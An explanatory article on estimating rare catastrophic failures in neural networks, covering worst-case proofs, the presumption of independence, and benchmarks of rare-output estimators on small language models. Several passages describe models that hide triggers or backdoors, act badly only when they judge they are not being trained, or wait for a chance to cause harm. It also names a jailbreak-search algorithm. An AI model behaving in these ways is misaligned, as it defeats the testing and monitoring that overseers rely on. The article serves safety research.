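# Safety claims about neural networks that fall between typical-case explanation and formal proof

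## What a safety claim about a neural network can say

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs look right. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, so nobody can establish that it is safe by reading them. Developers still have to make claims about its safety before they release it, such as that an assistant will refuse to help build a weapon or that it will not sabotage the code it writes.

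Safety claims about neural networks usually take one of two forms. A typical-case explanation describes how a network behaves on most inputs, often in terms of the internal features that produce the behaviour, but doesn't cover rare inputs. A worst-case guarantee is a proven statement about every input in a stated set. Researchers can partly explain large networks, but nobody can prove a guarantee about anything as complicated as harm. Intermediate claims include estimates of how often a rare failure occurs, proofs that hold on average over a stated range of inputs, evidence that a particular mechanism is absent, and checks that an answer came from the usual mechanism. Much of the theory behind them comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical ways to reason about networks too complex for people to understand.

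### The parts of a claim

A safety claim names a model, a kind of failure and a range of inputs, and rests on some kind of evidence. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an imaginary engineering assistant as its example. The model $M$ takes a project description $x$ and returns a suggested action $M(x)$. A second program, the catastrophe detector $C$, takes the action as input and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The model fails when $C$ returns 1. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, such as an assistant proposing a doomsday device. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count as catastrophic in this sense.

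The range of inputs matters as much as the definition of failure. A claim can cover only the inputs that somebody tried. It can cover an input distribution, written $D$, which states the probabilities with which inputs arise. Or it can cover everything that anyone could type. $D$ need not be a record of ordinary use. ARC suggests treating a red team, the people whose job is to provoke a model into misbehaving, as a process that generates inputs with certain probabilities. A team that found no failure may still have had a small chance of finding one, and one can ask how large that chance was. Under any $D$ the quantity of interest is

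$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the probability that an input drawn from $D$ makes the model fail. When the failure is too rare to appear in ordinary testing, this number is a tail probability.

That leaves the warrant, the reason for believing the claim. It can be a set of samples (runs of $M$ on inputs drawn from $D$), a proof, or a heuristic argument, which is the focus of ARC's work. A heuristic argument deduces a best guess from the network's weights and structure and leaves the guess open to correction. A number obtained this way is a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how far such an estimate can differ from one based on sampling. Suppose everything known about the structure of a function on $n$-bit strings suggests an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on each of a hundred strings tested. Sampling gives an average of 1, because it treats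 the hundred strings as representative. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to extend the value 1 to the other strings.

ARC accepts that sampling is almost certainly more accurate in this case. If the function does return 1 everywhere, ARC expects that there is a short explanation why, and wants the estimator to output 1 once it is given that explanation. Mechanistic estimates are useful when the failure never appears in a sample and the network's structure is the only evidence left.

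### One property stated five ways

The claims below all concern the same property, that the engineering assistant never proposes a catastrophic action, but they commit whoever makes them to very different things.

| Claim | Warrant | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ flagged none of a million test inputs. | The test log | An error in the log, such as a flagged output that nobody recorded |
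| On inputs drawn from $D$, $M$ fails less often than 3 times in a million, with 95% confidence. | A million independent samples from $D$, all clean | Further samples with a higher failure rate; evidence that the tests were not independent draws from $D$ |
| On inputs drawn from $D$, $M$ fails about once in $10^{18}$. | A heuristic argument from the weights | A connection between parts of the calculation that the argument treated as unrelated |
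| On inputs drawn from $D$, $M$ fails at most once in $10^{9}$. | A proof about the average over $D$ | A mistake in the proof, or a real model, detector or distribution that differs from the one in the proof |
| No input makes $M$ fail. | A proof about every input | One failing input |

Suppose a user finds one failing input the day after release. The claim about the million tests is still true, since the user's input was not among them. The failure is also consistent with the bound of 3 in a million, which allows thousands of failures in a billion uses, and with the proven average, which allows one failure in a billion. If the input came from $D$, the estimate of one in $10^{18}$ is very doubtful, because an event that rare is unlikely to be seen at all. The claim "No input makes $M$ fail" is false, so its proof contains an error.

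An input from outside $D$ cannot refute any of the claims about $D$, and this is their common weakness. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that unsampled failures matter because they can become much more likely when the inputs change.

### What a clean test record is worth

The second claim in the table follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the true failure rate under $D$. If the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

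$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such test runs would include at least one failure. A million tests without a failure therefore put the rate below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) observes that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of three in a million would produce 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, and each test requires running the detector as well as the model. ARC imagines a detector made up of several AI systems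 that deliberate over every output, which would take much more compute than producing the output.

*Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher's critical essay on ARC's programme, argues that 10,000 runs without a failure cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 1 in a trillion. At 1 in 100,000, all 10,000 runs would be free of failures about 90% of the time. Better sampling can get more information from the same computing power. For instance, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference.

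### Why explanations of typical behaviour miss rare failures

Looking inside a network does not necessarily make up for a shortage of samples. Much interpretability research relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn from samples to rebuild a model's internal activity from a short list of active features. If harmful inputs are so rare that the samples contain none, training does not push the autoencoder to learn the features that matter for harm. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be a good predictor of whether the assistant will act catastrophically but nearly useless for describing what it does on ordinary inputs.

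More data would not fix this. ARC worked out a variant of the autoencoder whose training objective can be calculated over a whole distribution, harmful inputs included, without drawing samples. But the objective is still an average, so inputs with a probability of one in a billion have almost no weight in it. ARC lists how to choose an objective sensitive to the right rare differences as a major open question for the approach.

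A network that adds up many weak mechanisms poses a harder problem, because there may be no lethality feature to find. Suppose the assistant issues a harmful plan whenever an internal score crosses a threshold. One strong, well-understood mechanism holds the score 158 units below the threshold. A thousand weak mechanisms each push the score up or down by one unit, with no visible pattern. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}$, about 32 units, so on 95% of inputs they move the score by less than 63. An explanation that mentions only the strong mechanism will correctly predict the network's behaviour on practically every input tested.

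The harmful plan appears when the weak mechanisms add up to more than 158, or five standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly 3 in 10 million. No single mechanism is responsible, and an auditor who examined each of the thousand would correctly judge it harmless. The failure rate depends on what the explanation left out, the structureless noise, which consists of many small effects that nobody has explained.

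### Why worst-case proof is out of reach

One way to prove a claim about a network is to run the network on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works. This is infeasible for a language model, because a prompt of a hundred tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms. At the other extreme, the trivial claim that a network is right at least 0% of the time has a one-line proof. Compact proofs lie in between and use knowledge of the network's internals to shorten the check. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes, discouragingly, from the compact proofs that researchers have built for a small network that the best bound a proof can give gets looser as the proof gets shorter.

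ARC argues that a proof must account for every way parts of the network interact, including interactions incidental to what the network does. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for it. In the example of the thousand weak mechanisms, the worst case is that all of them push the score up at once. That would raise it by 1,000 units, when 158 are enough for failure, so a proof that bounds each mechanism separately cannot rule out failure. A better proof would have to show that the mechanisms never line up, which means proving that they have no hidden pattern.

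Proofs of that kind are notoriously hard to find. The digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, eventually takes every positive integer to 1. It also seems to hold because no structure in the numbers makes it fail, and nobody has proved it either. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

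Harm has no formal definition either, and a proof needs one. ARC says it does not know how to build a detector $C$ that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model almost never sets off. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one's proposals, with extra time, the chance to question the stronger system, and instructions to flag whatever it does not understand. A sufficiently capable model might still know of catastrophic actions that the checker cannot recognise, and some harmless actions might trigger false alarms. A theorem about $C(M(x))$ would then cover only the checker's verdicts, and it could be true even if the assistant did serious damage.

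Computational complexity also limits what can be proved, however good the engineering. A model could misbehave exactly when its input satisfies a certain long logical formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can decide, for every such formula, whether any input satisfies it, and ARC notes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least as hard. If they are right, no efficient general technique can certify every network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can also contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Anyone who wants a claim about a large network that is stronger than a clean test record has to accept something weaker than proof.

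### The presumption of independence

A weaker alternative to proof is a default assumption. Suppose we know the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but nothing about how the two are related. Mathematicians informally treat them as independent, estimate $\mathbb{P}(A \text{ and } B)$ as $\mathbb{P}(A) \times \mathbb{P}(B)$, and revise the estimate if they find a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states this rule and credits an earlier formulation to the mathematician Terence Tao.

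The main illustration is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that are both prime and differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat the primality of $x$ and $x+2$ as independent, both are prime with probability $1/\ln^2 N$, and there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. But the two are not independent. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other dependencies lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise the original by about 30%. Nobody has proved that the corrected estimate is right, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it appears to agree with the counts.

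ARC applies the same reasoning to a neural network in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold of the model's output. For the engineering assistant they might be that the plan calls for a toxic substance, that it leaves out the containment, and that it disguises the omission. Suppose also that analysis of $M$ and $D$ turns up no connection between the three, and that each holds on one input in a million. The presumption of independence then gives

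$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing such a failure by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. ARC estimates that the structural route would take about three million, a million for each condition. That figure is somewhat low, since a million samples of a one-in-a-million event contain one occurrence on average and none about 37% of the time. Measuring each rate to within roughly 10% would take about a hundred occurrences of each event, or 300 million runs in total, which is still several billion times fewer than direct sampling would need.

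The estimate uses samples only for the three separate rates. The step from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-18}$ comes entirely from assuming that the conditions are independent.

### How a hidden correlation ruins the estimate

If the three conditions always occur together, the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate. Much weaker dependence can also make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the model contains a trigger that fires on one input in a billion and produces all three conditions at once. It raises the rate of each condition by only one part in a thousand, which three million samples are far too few to detect. Yet it makes the true failure rate at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. The estimate of $10^{-18}$ is about right only if any shared trigger is rarer than about one in $10^{18}$, and only the analysis of $M$ and $D$ can establish whether it is.

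This is also the case that worries safety researchers most. An assistant that sometimes tries to cause a leak would have one reason to use a toxic substance, omit the containment and hide the omission. Without that aim, the three would happen together only by coincidence.

ARC gives a version small enough to check by hand. A circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$) both hold. This happens only when all three bits are 1, so the true probability is 1/8. Each bracket holds with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16, which is too low because both brackets contain $x_2$.

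Correlation causes problems for sums as well as for products. In the earlier example of a thousand weak mechanisms, suppose that a faint common influence gives every pair a correlation of 0.001. Detecting this in any one pair would take several million samples, but across half a million pairs it doubles the variance of the sum. If the sum is still normally distributed, the threshold is now about 3.5 standard deviations away instead of 5, and the failure rate rises from 3 in 10 million to about 2 in 10,000.

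An argument that new information can overturn is defeasible, whereas no later discovery can weaken a correct proof. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with pairs of consecutive numbers. By the reasoning that worked for twin primes, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ primes $x$ up to $N$ for which $x+1$ is also prime, and with probability 1 there are infinitely many. A simple observation overturns this conclusion. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The argument assigned probability 1 to a falsehood because its probabilities accounted for bad luck but not for the chance of an overlooked connection.

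The calculated failure rate of $10^{-18}$ therefore doesn't measure how confident anyone should be in a safety claim. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis missed a shared trigger with a rate of one in a billion. That possibility alone adds $10^{-11}$ to the reviewer's estimate of the failure rate, which is ten million times the calculated figure. The quality of the search for connections matters far more than the precision of the separate rates. ARC takes the same view, and hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, whereas a proof would allow for every possible structure.

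A valid heuristic argument, unlike a valid proof, can move its reader further from the truth, so it also matters who searches for the arguments. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. The best initial guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the best guess to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the correct argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who looks only for arguments that push the estimate one way can usually make it badly wrong. A developer who looks only for reasons why a model is safe is in this position, even if they are honest.

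ARC proposes building the explanation during training so that it doesn't miss structure in the network. Any hidden pattern in the weights got there because training selected for it, so a second process that follows training might be able to record the pattern as it forms, at worst doubling the compute needed to make the model. ARC presents this as a conjecture about networks in general, and its approach depends heavily on that conjecture.

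Even a complete record of the network would omit some correlations, because they exist in the world and not in the network. The former ARC researcher's essay imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, with each trait found in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind things may well also write untrue ones, and the model's weights need not reflect how often they do. By the essay's account, ARC replies that an estimate need only include the correlations the model has learned. The researcher finds this reasonable but thinks it concedes a lot, because such an estimate could not forecast how often ordinary users will trigger some odd misbehaviour. The model contains no information about that either.

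ARC asks only for a rough estimate of how likely a model is to take a catastrophic action, rather than a forecast. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a model that is not trying to cause harm should almost never take one by accident, while a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm will occasionally misjudge when to act. The gap between those two rates should be enormous, so an estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two kinds of model, provided the detector has at least some chance of recognising the action.

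## Estimating the chance of rare outputs in language models

Nobody could check the estimate of $10^{-18}$ for the engineering assistant, because the assistant is imaginary and such a failure would never turn up in a sample. Testing low probability estimation requires an event that is too rare to appear in a modest sample but common enough to count in a very large one. Wu and Hilton (2024) built such a test at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using language models small enough to run billions of times.

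### A test with known answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and the scores determine which token comes next. Deployed models usually pick the next token at random, favouring high scores. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token, so each input $x$ has exactly one output $M(x)$. In place of a catastrophe they chose a target token $t$ and asked how often it comes out on top:

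$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

The target tokens are harmless, and it is easy to check whether the model produced $t$. The test therefore needs no catastrophe detector and isolates the problem of estimating a small probability.

The three models were transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Inputs came from eight distributions, each of which picks every token independently. One produces hexadecimal strings, one English words and one Spanish words. Three imitate fragments of Python code, and another puts capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The last fills in a pattern of the form "A for … R for …", which a model can learn to continue. Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and most look like nonsense. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and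 finalised them before trying the other four. Results were similar on both sets.

For each model and distribution, the researchers ran $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came out. They then randomly picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536. By the $3/n$ rule, if a token never appears in that many runs, this shows only that its rate is below about 5 in 100,000, which is true of every target. In the comparison, they therefore replaced ordinary sampling with the best available constant, used as the estimate for every token.

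### Searching for inputs that trigger the output

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the rare output common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs $t$ only when the input contains a particular word, and $D$ includes that word once in a million inputs. Now draw inputs from an altered distribution $Q$ that includes it half the time. Half the runs will produce $t$. Each of these inputs is less likely under $D$ than under $Q$, by a factor of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, so each one counts as $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of a success. The average over all runs is $10^{-6}$, which is the right answer, and a few dozen runs are enough to get close to it. In general,

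$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. The equation holds for any $Q$ that gives every triggering input some chance of appearing. The hard part is finding a $Q$ that makes them appear often, and Wu and Hilton tried two ways.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities at each position. It uses the model's gradient to approximate linearly how much the logit of $t$ would rise if a given token stood at a given position. It turns this into a score $s$ for each token and position and multiplies the token's original probability by $e^{s/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ changes the probabilities more. The scores should be averages over inputs from the new distribution $Q$, but $Q$ depends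 on the scores, so the method starts from the original distribution $D$ and, in each of 256 rounds, draws 256 inputs and updates a running average of the scores. Each round also gives an importance-sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the mean of these.

Sampling each token independently cannot capture combinations of tokens, such as when the logit of $t$ is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling therefore weights whole inputs, with $Q(x)$ proportional to $D(x) \cdot e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the logit of $t$ on input $x$. Sampling directly from $Q$ is infeasible because it would require summing the weights of all possible inputs, so the method takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input $x$ with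 frequency $Q(x)$ in the long run. The proposal step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that attackers use to find prompts that break a model's safety training. The method discards the first third of the walk to reduce the influence of the starting point.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

The other two methods don't look for triggering inputs. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs from $D$, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would output $t$.

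The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the logit of $t$ falls below the highest logit on each input. It treats these shortfalls as roughly normally distributed and estimates the chance that $t$ has the highest logit.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the presumption of independence. Just before computing its logits, a transformer has reduced the input to a vector, which has 512 entries in these models. The logits are a fixed linear function of this vector, so it alone determines which token has the highest logit. The method collects the vectors for $n$ inputs and rescales them to have the same variance in every direction, which makes perpendicular directions uncorrelated. It then chooses one direction and splits each rescaled vector into the part along that direction, $a^{(i)}$, and the remainder, $b^{(i)}$.

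Across the samples the two parts are uncorrelated. The method goes further and treats them as independent. In that case the $a$ from one input could just as well have occurred with the $b$ from another, and the $n$ observed vectors supply $n^2$ combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations in which $t$ wins:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\},$$

where $S$ is the set of vectors for which $t$ has the highest logit.

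For example, let $a$ and $b$ be single numbers, and suppose the model outputs $t$ when their sum exceeds 8. Three inputs give the pairs (4, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), with sums of 5, 6 and 4, so $t$ never appears. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives nine sums. Only one exceeds 8, the 4 from the first input plus the 5 from the second, so the method estimates the probability of $t$ at 1 in 9. With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The computer can count the combinations that produce $t$ without checking each one, because for any given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce $t$ form a single interval. It sorts the $a$ values once and looks up how many fall inside the interval for each $b$.

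The gain depends on the choice of direction. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with $a$ and $b$ as independent, normally distributed numbers. If $t$ wins whenever $a$ alone is large enough, recombining adds nothing, and detecting an event of probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ samples. If $t$ wins when $a + b$ is large enough, it takes about $p^{-1/2}$ samples, and if the condition is on $a + 2b$, about $p^{-5/9}$. For a one-in-a-billion event, the three cases need about a billion, 32,000 and 100,000 samples. The budget of 65,536 lies between the last two, so even a moderately uneven split would miss the rarest targets. Since $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ the other 511, the direction has to matter far more than a typical one. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that makes $t$ win. If the activations were normally distributed, that would be the most probable of the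 vectors that produce $t$.

### How the methods compared

To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two agree. Squared error would be useless here. Estimating $10^{-10}$ for an event of probability $10^{-100}$ gives a tiny squared error, although the estimate is wrong by 90 orders of magnitude. The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It also punishes underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

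An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's outputs through an adjustable curve, $ax^c + b$, before scoring. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss on tokens with known probabilities, and scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens. The Gaussian method uses a similar curve. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

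| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size, and the Gaussian method barely improved on the constant. None of the methods was precise. The best loss on the four-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get if all its estimates were 11 times too high or all were about 4 times too low. Token gradients worked best on the one-layer model and Metropolis–Hastings on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens.

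The results behind these averages vary a lot by type of input. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings scored 0.55 on the "A for …" pattern, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored 2.39, barely better than the constant. On Spanish text, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat Metropolis–Hastings at all three model sizes. No method worked well on hexadecimal strings for the four-layer model.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with a larger budget but levelled off before it matched the importance-sampling methods. More samples would have fixed an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits the method. The two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, and more samples cannot remove the resulting error.

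### Why the less accurate methods matter

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds an input that triggers the output. Red teams also search for such inputs, as do developers using adversarial training, who then train the model on the inputs they find. Any red-teaming method can be converted into an importance sampler, provided someone can compute the ratios $D(x)/Q(x)$. Conversely, training a model to lower a failure rate estimated by importance sampling would amount to finding failures and correcting them. Developers already do this, but defences trained against one search method often fail against another.

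Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without an example of an input that produces it. If the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, training could lower it even when nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. No feasible search can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate, because treating the bits as random gives $2^{-256}$.

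They consider a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. Searching for inputs that trigger the bad behavior might fail, because the signs of deployment might be as hard to find as an input that produces a given hash. They suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and estimating the chance of catastrophe under it.

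Treating the hash function as random works because its output has no usable structure, but a hidden trigger in a model is a form of structure. If the trigger never fires in 65,536 ordinary runs, the activations from those runs may contain no trace of what it does, and recombining them will not create one. Extrapolation can work without a failing input, but only if the ordinary activations already contain the components that produce the failure.

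The experiment is also limited to single-token outputs, which are far from the failures that matter. A filter could block a single token, while serious misbehaviour unfolds over long outputs and sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest a partial remedy, defining the failure by a second model's output. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This definition is precise enough to estimate the failure's probability, but any mistakes GPT-4 makes about the code carry over into the estimate.

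### When the estimate is zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how the original comparison handled estimates of zero. The adjustable curve replaces each zero with a small positive number, and choosing that number requires knowing the true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown failure rate doesn't know them, so their estimate stays at zero. Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark with the same models, distributions and range of probabilities, but scored the raw estimates.

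For this they needed a loss that stays finite at zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

$$B(p, q) = \int_p^q \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

with $p$ the true probability and $q$ the estimate, as before. The integral runs from the truth to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth along the way, with more weight on values near zero. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the total finite when $q = 0$. A further factor, $p^{\alpha-2}$, puts rare and less rare events on the same scale.

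The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 3. With the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu use at this $\alpha$, an estimate of zero for a one-in-ten-million event gives a loss of about 330. They suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

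They also propose a new estimator, which applies the established technique of adaptive multilevel splitting to a network's activations. Splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of moderately likely ones. The estimator starts from 2,000 activation vectors that the model produces on ordinary inputs. Each vector's score is the logit of $t$ minus the highest other logit, and nearly all the scores are negative. The procedure sets a threshold that about 40% of the vectors clear, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then applies 900 small random moves to each copy so that the copies spread out, rejecting any move that takes the vector below the threshold. Each round raises the threshold until it reaches zero, above which $t$ has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the survival rates. If 40% survive each round, 23 rounds give a probability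 just under one in a billion.

Without a rule for which activations are plausible, the random moves would make the vectors drift to values that no input could produce. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution for this rule, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. They call the estimator Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. The table gives average losses on the raw estimates.

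| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

The importance-sampling methods did best in the original comparison but worst in this one. For the rarest targets they often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which the new loss penalizes heavily. The penalty depends on $\varepsilon$, so how far these methods trail the others partly reflects a judgement about how bad a zero estimate is. A heavy penalty seems right in a safety setting, because a developer who sees a reported failure rate of zero may stop looking for failures. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug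 in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

Which of the two activation methods is better depends on how underestimates and overestimates are penalized. When both are penalized equally, multilevel splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better at every size, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a conservative auditor might prefer such a method, while a developer who has to deal with every false alarm might prefer the less biased one.

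Overestimating protects an auditor only if the method does it reliably, and nothing in Quadratic Logit Decomposition ensures that. On hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, its average loss at $\alpha = 2$ is 14,600. Some of its estimates must have been far too low, because at that setting even an estimate of 1 for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss below 20. The upward bias comes from how most of these activations happen to depend on one another, and a hidden trigger would push the error toward underestimation.

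Multilevel splitting can be inaccurate if it assumes the wrong shape for the tails. Parulekar and Liu tested it on the two-layer model with twelve target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. One of the twelve estimates was at least a thousand times too low with the Student-t curve they had chosen, and eleven were with a normal curve. They had tuned the method on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which ordinary sampling can measure, and an auditor could do the same. But a curve that works for one-in-100,000 events may not work for one-in-a-billion events, where the auditor would have no measurements to check it against. The procedure may also reach some activations that no input can produce.

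The benchmark measures the rarest probabilities imprecisely. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should appear about four times in $2^{32}$ runs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, multilevel splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the symmetric loss, and its advantage was mostly on the rarer of the remaining targets. Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target.

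### Forecasting from samples on large models

All these experiments use models of at most four layers. Work on larger models mostly studies how rarely a given prompt produces a bad answer when the model picks its words at random, rather than how rarely an input triggers a fixed output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses a hundred times may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and forecast its highest value in a much larger set, without examining the model's internals.

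The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues give each query a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$, where $P$ is its elicitation probability, so the score increases with $P$. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$ is approximately linear in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to estimate the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment.

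The line means that $-\ln P$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. Ignoring its sign, the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of 4.5, or a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 should have an exponent of about 3.4, or about 4 in 10,000, which is far higher than the probability for any query in the evaluation.

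To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which they could compute exactly from a single run of the model. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce the harmful output.

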